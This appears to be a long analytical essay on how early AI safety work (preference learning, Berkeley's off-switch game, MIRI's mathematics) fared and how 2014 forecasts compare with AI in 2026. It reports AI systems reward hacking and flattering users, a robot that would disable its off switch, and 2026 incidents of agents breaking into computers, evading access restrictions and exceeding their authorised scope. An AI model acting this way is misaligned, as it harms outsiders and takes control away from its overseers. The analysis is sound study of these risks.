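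Of the four lines of work, this one had by far the greatest effect on systems in use. It also made them safer in some respects. For example, InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3 in tasks that required it to rely on a given text. But the method rewards what people approve of, which is not always what is good for them. The robot hand exploited that difference in 2017, and language models exploit it when they agree with a mistaken user. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count this sycophancy as a well-documented form of reward hacking. The weakness becomes more serious as AI is used for work that people cannot judge.

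Preference learning also did not replace fixed objectives for long. The reasoning models that cheated on METR's tests had learned partly from automatic marking of their answers. Such marking is inexpensive and objective, but it brings back the problem that human judgement was supposed to solve.

### Did it mainly speed up commercial AI?

Some people in AI safety concluded that preference learning had done more harm than good, because a method that makes AI obey instructions also makes it easier to sell. ChatGPT drew enormous public attention, Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI two months later, and competitors hurried to release their products. In their view, safety researchers had supplied what a commercial product still lacked, leaving less time to solve the harder problems.

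Christiano answered in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He still defended his reasons for working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020. He argued that it was the simplest plausible way to train a system towards goals that people can recognise but cannot specify, and that researchers needed to get it working before they could study what to do when people cannot judge the results. He thought it had sped up AI only slightly, because developers could have made models useful in other ways, such as by training them to imitate good answers, and would probably have adopted human feedback before long anyway. He added that holding it back might have left people unaware of how capable the underlying models were, so that progress would have come later but more suddenly.

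He warned against treating progress in human feedback as progress in alignment, and thought further work should address problems the basic method leaves unsolved.

The InstructGPT results partly support both sides. Imitation alone improved GPT-3 considerably, as Christiano's argument requires, but people preferred the models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. A small model that beats one over a hundred times its size can also save a company a lot of money on computing. But these results compare the quality of answers, so they cannot show how many months sooner investors arrived because of the research.

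Christiano was judging his own work. Part of his defence is that companies would soon have developed the method themselves, but if so, the early research did little good as well as little harm. His defence fully succeeds only if the research's safety benefits depended more on an early start than its commercial effects did. This could be true if safety researchers used the extra time to study the method's failures, which companies had less reason to investigate.

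By the reasoning in the worked example of lead times, bringing human-level AI forward by a year loses a year of preparation, just as starting a year late does. If preference learning brought human-level AI forward by six months, the research was worthwhile only if it also shortened the remaining safety work by more than six months. Nobody has measured either number. Someone who thinks human feedback contributes nothing to controlling superintelligence should regard even a small acceleration as a loss, while someone who expects later methods to build on it can accept a larger one.

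The idea of learning from human judgements was older than the safety field's interest in it. In 2008, Peter Stone, who chaired the first AI100 panel, worked with Bradley Knox on a system that let a person train a program by rewarding or criticising its actions. Christiano and his colleagues made this kind of method work with deep neural networks and little human time. Given this earlier work, someone else would probably have done the same within a few years, though perhaps without looking for ways an agent deceives its judge.

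### When would a machine accept being switched off?

Russell's group at Berkeley studied machines designed to be uncertain about what people want. The work built on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from what they do. Russell and Andrew Ng had developed algorithms for this in a 2000 paper. Ng had therefore helped create one of the tools that safety researchers would use, though he said fifteen years later that he did not know how to work productively on evil AI.

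People who act only for themselves may reveal little about their wishes to a robot that learns by watching them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) treated this problem as a game in which a person and a robot share the goal of making the person do well, but only the person knows what that means.

In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth 1. But the robot would then infer that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. She therefore does better by choosing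 items that teach the robot her preferences, but a robot that assumes she is acting as she would alone would misread her choice.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same group, applies this idea to Hawking's question about whether people could simply pull the plug. A robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Let U be the plan's value to the person, which the robot does not know. If the person knows U and always decides correctly, she stops every plan for which U is negative. The robot compares

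- acting at once, worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs;
- switching itself off, worth 0;
- letting the person decide, worth E[max(U, 0)].

The third value can never be lower than the other two, and it is higher whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Suppose it gives an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 8, because she prevents the bad outcome. The robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone because her switching it off is evidence of what she wants.

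The result holds only if the robot is uncertain about the person's wishes and she is a good enough judge. If she errs with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so this robot should let her decide only if she errs less than a third of the time. With the same values at stake, a robot that is 99% sure its plan is good should let her decide only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by waiting, and if she ever makes mistakes, it does better by disabling the switch.

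This was an advance on the argument Hawking had borrowed from Omohundro, because it identified a kind of machine that would not try to stay switched on and the exact conditions under which it would stop cooperating. However, the game assumes that the robot's goal is already to serve the person and that its beliefs include the truth. People need an off switch in case programmers make mistakes, but Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a mistake in the robot's initial beliefs, or in how it updates them, may lead it to ignore a command to shut down.

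The theory has had little visible effect on products. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the field was a long way from practical systems of this kind, and the companies that make today's assistants do not generally train them as players in such a game. A language model learns from a reward model that its developers treat as correct, whereas the Berkeley robot remains uncertain about its objective. This research would also have been less likely without concern about long-term risk, because customers were not asking for machines that are uncertain about their orders. The 2015 grants paid for projects at Berkeley and Oxford on learning preferences from behaviour, according to Kumar. There is little sign that the research did harm, though it could if someone took a theorem about an ideal robot as evidence that a real one is safe.

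### The mathematics of trustworthy machines

MIRI, the Californian institute, committed most heavily to preparing before anyone knew what human-level AI would look like. It wanted a theory of how a highly capable machine should reason, which people could then use to design a safe one. A grant proposal on the Future of Life Institute's list defends this approach by citing Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived an equation for the motion of rockets in 1903, decades before anyone flew one into space. The equation describes ideal conditions, but engineers used it as a first step towards dealing with real ones.

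One problem MIRI studied was how a machine that redesigns itself could establish that its next version was safe. Suppose the machine takes only actions it can prove are safe, and its successor will do the same. Before building the successor, the machine has to prove that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. But Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that a consistent proof system powerful enough to do arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If the successor uses equally powerful rules of proof, the machine cannot prove that those rules never lead to a false conclusion. It can do so for a successor with weaker rules, but after many redesigns little reasoning power would remain.

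MIRI made progress on related questions. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, described a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and showed that a reasoner using it can come to trust its own future beliefs. The method would take far too long to run on any real computer. MIRI researchers also helped define corrigibility, meaning that an AI does not resist people's attempts to correct it or switch it off, but the first solutions they examined did not meet all their requirements.

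Other grantees thought the whole approach was mistaken. Researchers at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, whose proposal was also on the Future of Life Institute's list, objected that proofs about self-improving machines rely on unrealistic assumptions and so end up "not proving much at all". They preferred to test small changes against experience. Leading AI systems came from training on experience, not from proofs, although the companies that built them did not follow IDSIA's plan.

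In 2017, MIRI started new lines of research alongside its older mathematical work, and in 2018 it decided to keep most new results private. It reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the newer research had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI said that it now thought alignment research in general was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it was giving priority to persuading governments and the public to halt the development of more powerful AI.

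This is an institute's account of itself, but organisations that depend on donors have little reason to exaggerate their failures. The account fits Ord's prediction that specific technical work done early would lose most of its value, but it does not prove that the work came too early, since a problem may be just as hard for people who start later. MIRI would say this is why nobody should build superintelligence yet.

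Very little of the mathematics was used in deployed systems, and hardly anyone else would have done it. Its clearest legacy is a set of concepts. METR, for instance, uses the word "corrigible" when explaining why reward hacking in training might favour badly aligned models. The main drawback was that able people spent time on this work when they might have studied neural networks instead. MIRI kept some results private, so outsiders cannot fully assess what that time produced.

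### How the field grew

The 2015 programme was partly meant to recruit researchers to the field. Open Philanthropy saw growing the field as the main purpose of its grant, and reported that Russell had persuaded the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, to include similar language in a call for proposals.

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that organisations working on AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff on technical AI safety and 500 on related matters such as policy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The figures leave out many academics and engineers whose work on reliability or security might help, and they depend on his judgement of how many staff at a large company do safety research. They are rough, but a field of roughly 1,100 is clearly much larger than the one Hawking complained about,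 and about eleven times the 100 people Robin Hanson thought would be enough.

The number of technical researchers doubled in three years. If that growth resulted from recruitment that began in 2015, starting three years later would have left the field with about 300 of them in 2025 instead of 600. But ChatGPT made AI a subject of worldwide concern, and many of the newcomers might have joined regardless of what anyone did in 2015. The early grants deserve less credit for the newcomers than for the people who were ready to teach and employ them.

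The growth in safety research did not always lead to more caution. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, the first two names on *Concrete Problems*, later helped to found Anthropic, which now competes to build the most capable models. OpenAI had also been founded, in December 2015, partly out of concern about safety. Supporters of these companies say that researchers need access to advanced models to make them safe, and that it is better for cautious people to lead than to follow. Critics reply that each new competitor pushes the others to hurry. If the critics are right, the early movement did the most harm through the companies its members started, and that harm was greater than any single technique could have caused.

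### Without a world to compare

No one can observe what would have happened if researchers had followed Ng's advice instead of Hawking's, but one can roughly estimate the difference by looking at how close other people were to each result. Three physicists independently saw within about a week that fission might allow a chain reaction, so clearly none of them was essential. By that test, preference learning probably arrived a few years early at most, since others were already working on similar methods. Fewer people were working on ideas like the off-switch game and MIRI's theorems, so those results probably depended more on early concern about AI, but they have affected fewer machines.

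Anyone who judged early research only by preference learning, the method behind ChatGPT, would overrate that research. Preference learning attracts attention because it succeeded, while most of the 37 projects from 2015 are little known.

The strongest form of the critics' claim, that nobody could do useful work so early, was wrong. Within three years of Hawking's article, researchers studying existing machines had described a fault that still affects models in 2026 and built a training method that nearly all assistants came to use. This result doesn't contradict Hanson, who objected to designing controls for systems whose form nobody knew. MIRI's experience gives his objection some support.

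An assistant that follows instructions is safer in daily use, but that doesn't show that the research reduced the danger Hawking warned about. The methods have never been used to control a superintelligence, and their record so far is not evidence of whether they could.

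## How do the forecasts of 2014 compare with the AI of 2026?

Nobody has yet built human-level AI, let alone a superintelligence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimated that the company's coding agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. No AI of 2014 could have attempted such work, but the agents still failed at more than half of these tasks.

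### Grading the forecasts

Murray Shanahan told the BBC in December 2014 that he did not expect human-level AI within the next 10 to 20 years. So far he has been right, though the 20 years do not end until December 2034. He also gave better than even odds of human-level AI within 30 years, and told TechRadar that progress would be a lot quicker once somebody found a missing piece of the puzzle.

Tony Cohn was more confident. Ingham and Mollard quote him as saying that full AI would "certainly" not come in his lifetime and was many decades away at the 2014 rate of progress. Twelve years is too short to test that forecast. Progress has since sped up, so Cohn could now give an earlier date without contradicting what he said.

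A vaguer forecast in the same AFP article has partly failed. Several experts thought "true" AI, which the reporters loosely defined as a machine that can pass for a human or think creatively, was at best decades away. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants exchanged text messages with a person and a program for five minutes, then said which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character. But passing for human was always a poor test of true AI. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, a chatbot called Cleverbot was already fooling a high proportion of people in 2014, and its creator, Rollo Carpenter, still expected full AI to take a few decades.

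Andrew Ng's remark that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away can't be judged right or wrong, because he said "maybe" and added "I don't know". He was more definite when he told Splinter that he saw no realistic path from the software of the day to software that would turn evil. Today's leading models are neural networks, as Ng's own systems were, and in 2026 some of them broke into other organisations' computers although nobody had asked them to. So there was a path to software that does harm nobody requested, but nothing has shown Ng to be wrong if "evil" means malicious.

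Hawking gave no date for human-level AI. Tegmark records that he advised people to distrust anyone who was sure it would or would not arrive within a lifetime. That advice has held up, since forecasters still disagree by decades, but advice so cautious was unlikely to be proved wrong. His forecast that computers would overtake people within 100 years runs until 2115.

| Person | Claim | Grade in November 2026 |
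|---|---|---|
| Shanahan | No human-level AI within 10 years | Borne out |
| Shanahan | None within 20 years | Undecided until December 2034 |
| Cohn | Not in his lifetime, and many decades away | Undecided |
| Carpenter | Full AI within a few decades | Undecided |
| Experts in the AFP article | A machine that passes for human is at best decades away | Refuted |
| Ng | Evil AI is perhaps hundreds of years away | Undecided, and too vague to refute |
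| Ng | No realistic path to it from the software of 2015 | Refuted if unrequested harm counts, otherwise undecided |
| Hawking | Nobody can be sure whether it will come within a lifetime | Borne out so far |
| Hawking | Computers will overtake people within 100 years | Undecided until 2115 |

### Measuring the distance covered

Most of these claims cover such long periods that the calendar reveals little about them. Measures of what AI can do are more informative. The best known is METR's time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

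chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The hours measure how long people take, and the model may finish much faster.

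Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, by the stricter standard of 80% success, the horizon grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. On 20 November, METR published a new version that includes much longer tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year.

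The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

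However, a tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete does not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones, although both increases are tenfold.

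Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace many office workers. Naam objects that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks. From figures published by Google and OpenAI, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Naam thinks the gap is too large for this to explain fully.

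OpenAI's figures support him on the size of the gap. If agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon on that work is probably about three hours at most, less than a tenth of a 40-hour week. But the same figures show fast progress. In October the agents completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. The length of task they can complete at the March success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, though METR's doubling time would imply almost a fourfold increase. This comparison is rough because staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave agents as the agents improved, a caution from OpenAI reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

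When the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% by September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch had meanwhile corrected many faulty problems and cut the set from 50 to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot account for most of the rise.

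Mathematics and coding suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress has been weaker on tasks where a computer cannot do this. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, was not surprised. These weaknesses are the clearest reason to say human-level AI has not arrived, because choosing what to study and judging an argument are also intellectual tasks.

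### When forecasters now expect human-level AI

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, does well in language and school mathematics tests, and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
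| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The dates from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, are from July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey's two dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree by 2100 that such AI has arrived. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

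These forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. A system could meet Metaculus's easier standard and still be useless for much office work, while the institute's standard requires more than human-level AI. The forecasts also differ because people made them at different times. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before much of the year's progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, as saying in November that the explosion would come in 2027 "after all". The article adds that most people who worry about such risks still expect the worst dangers to be years away, not months.

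Commentators disagree about how accurate *AI 2027* has been so far. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi considers AI research to be several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of task AI can do in real work by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, because thezvi is looking at the speed of research and Naam at how much AI can do alone. An assistant that needs frequent correction can still make its users much faster.

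### AI that builds AI

Hawking feared an AI that redesigns itself. Today's systems already help build their successors. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people supervised it.

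The quarter of the work that AI leads is a separate measure from how much faster the work goes. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and considered a higher figure plausible.

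METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company examining data and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-defined tasks. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

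The figure depends heavily on what METR compares. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR also acknowledges in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

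METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI. AI would then be making progress about two-thirds faster, well short of doubling it. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

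Outsiders cannot resolve this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the removal makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes might help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey gave little support to Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automated research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they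 had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. According to the iXBT article, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of Epoch's index. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch measured across the field from late 2024. Specialists at OpenAI said that the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people, though one researcher credited an agent with suggesting important ones. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

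Hawking was right that AI would speed up the design of AI, but it does not yet do so on its own. We can't tell from one measurement of a doubled pace whether the pace will keep increasing. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old one, the next five years will bring ten years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it doubles again every year, they will bring 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 years' worth. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

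### Incidents and pauses

METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI before the summer of 2026. Its *Progress Report March – June 2026* concluded that agents at AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing.

In the break-in at Hugging Face that July, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during incorrectly set up tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In both cases people lost control of AI systems, and outsiders bore some of the harm. People found out and stopped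 the agents, but they might not be able to stop a system that redesigned itself faster than they could respond.

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access, and the company paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). By late November OpenAI had released the next version, which the commentator thezvi describes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* as extremely capable but poor at working out what users want.

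The pauses show that developers can respond to a warning within weeks, as people who want to wait for warning signs would hope. OpenAI also put more people onto safety. The working time it recorded for safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the July break-in. But the pauses were short and voluntary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Several competitors supported him, but Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. When Amodei made the call, METR was inside Anthropic, measuring how much the company had sped up.

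### Jobs

In 2015 Ng thought machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had, and in 2016 he expected AI to start replacing jobs within a couple of years. No large loss of jobs followed in that time. Since then, researchers have found different results for different groups of workers.

In *No Widespread Displacement*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025) used the US Census Bureau's monthly household survey and found no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

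The two results conflict less than they seem to. If young people in exposed occupations made up 1% of all workers, a 19% fall in their employment would reduce the total by only about 0.2%, too little to notice among ordinary economic fluctuations. AI's role in the gap is also hard to show, because employers may have cut junior posts for other reasons. Adoption is still limited. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Hawking feared that the owners of machines would keep most of the wealth. These studies do not test that fear, which concerns a later stage.

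### Judging people by the outcome

People's beliefs and choices about AI should be judged by the evidence they had at the time, not by what happened later. Starting safety research in 2015 could have been right even if AI never becomes dangerous, just as it is right to wear a seat belt on a journey without an accident. A sceptic could also have been reasonable in 2015 even if AI causes a disaster in 2030.

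The outcome is only weak evidence about who had the better forecast. Shanahan, a contributor to the website Edge, put the probability of artificial general intelligence at about 1% within ten years and 10% within thirty. Someone more worried might have said 10% within ten years. Shanahan would then have given a 99% chance to the actual result, that it did not arrive in that time, and the other forecaster 90%, so the evidence favours Shanahan by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. If it had arrived, the evidence would have favoured the other forecaster by 10 to 1. Shanahan's success over the first ten years therefore gives little reason to trust him over someone who was moderately more worried.

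By this standard Shanahan reasoned well, because he gave a period and rough odds and still favoured some preparation. Ng had good reason to say in 2015 that he could not see how the software of the day would become dangerous, because it learned so inefficiently, but this was weaker evidence that no path to danger existed. Cohn may yet be right about the date, but he gave no reason to justify "certainly".

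### What remains of the sceptics' case

The premise that has weakened most is that the techniques of 2015 led nowhere near dangerous AI. Neural networks needed new designs, much more computing power and reinforcement learning, but developers did not have to start again. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, told AFP in 2014 that the motivation to survive was key to AI and very difficult to put into a machine. AI has become far more capable without anyone solving that problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so because they were trying to pass a test, which did not require a wish to survive.

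Creativity is a less clear case. Ng thought computers would become creative some day, but perhaps not for hundreds of years. A model that solves research-level mathematics problems does something most people in 2015 would have called creative, but METR's staff could not use any of the tests that models invented for them.

Ng's claim that human-level AI requires "significantly different algorithms" could still be true. The methods that produced the recent gains work best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. If skill at such tasks carries over to tasks that require judgement, developers may reach human-level AI by extending what they already have. If it does not, they still need a new idea, and nobody can say how long it will take to find one.
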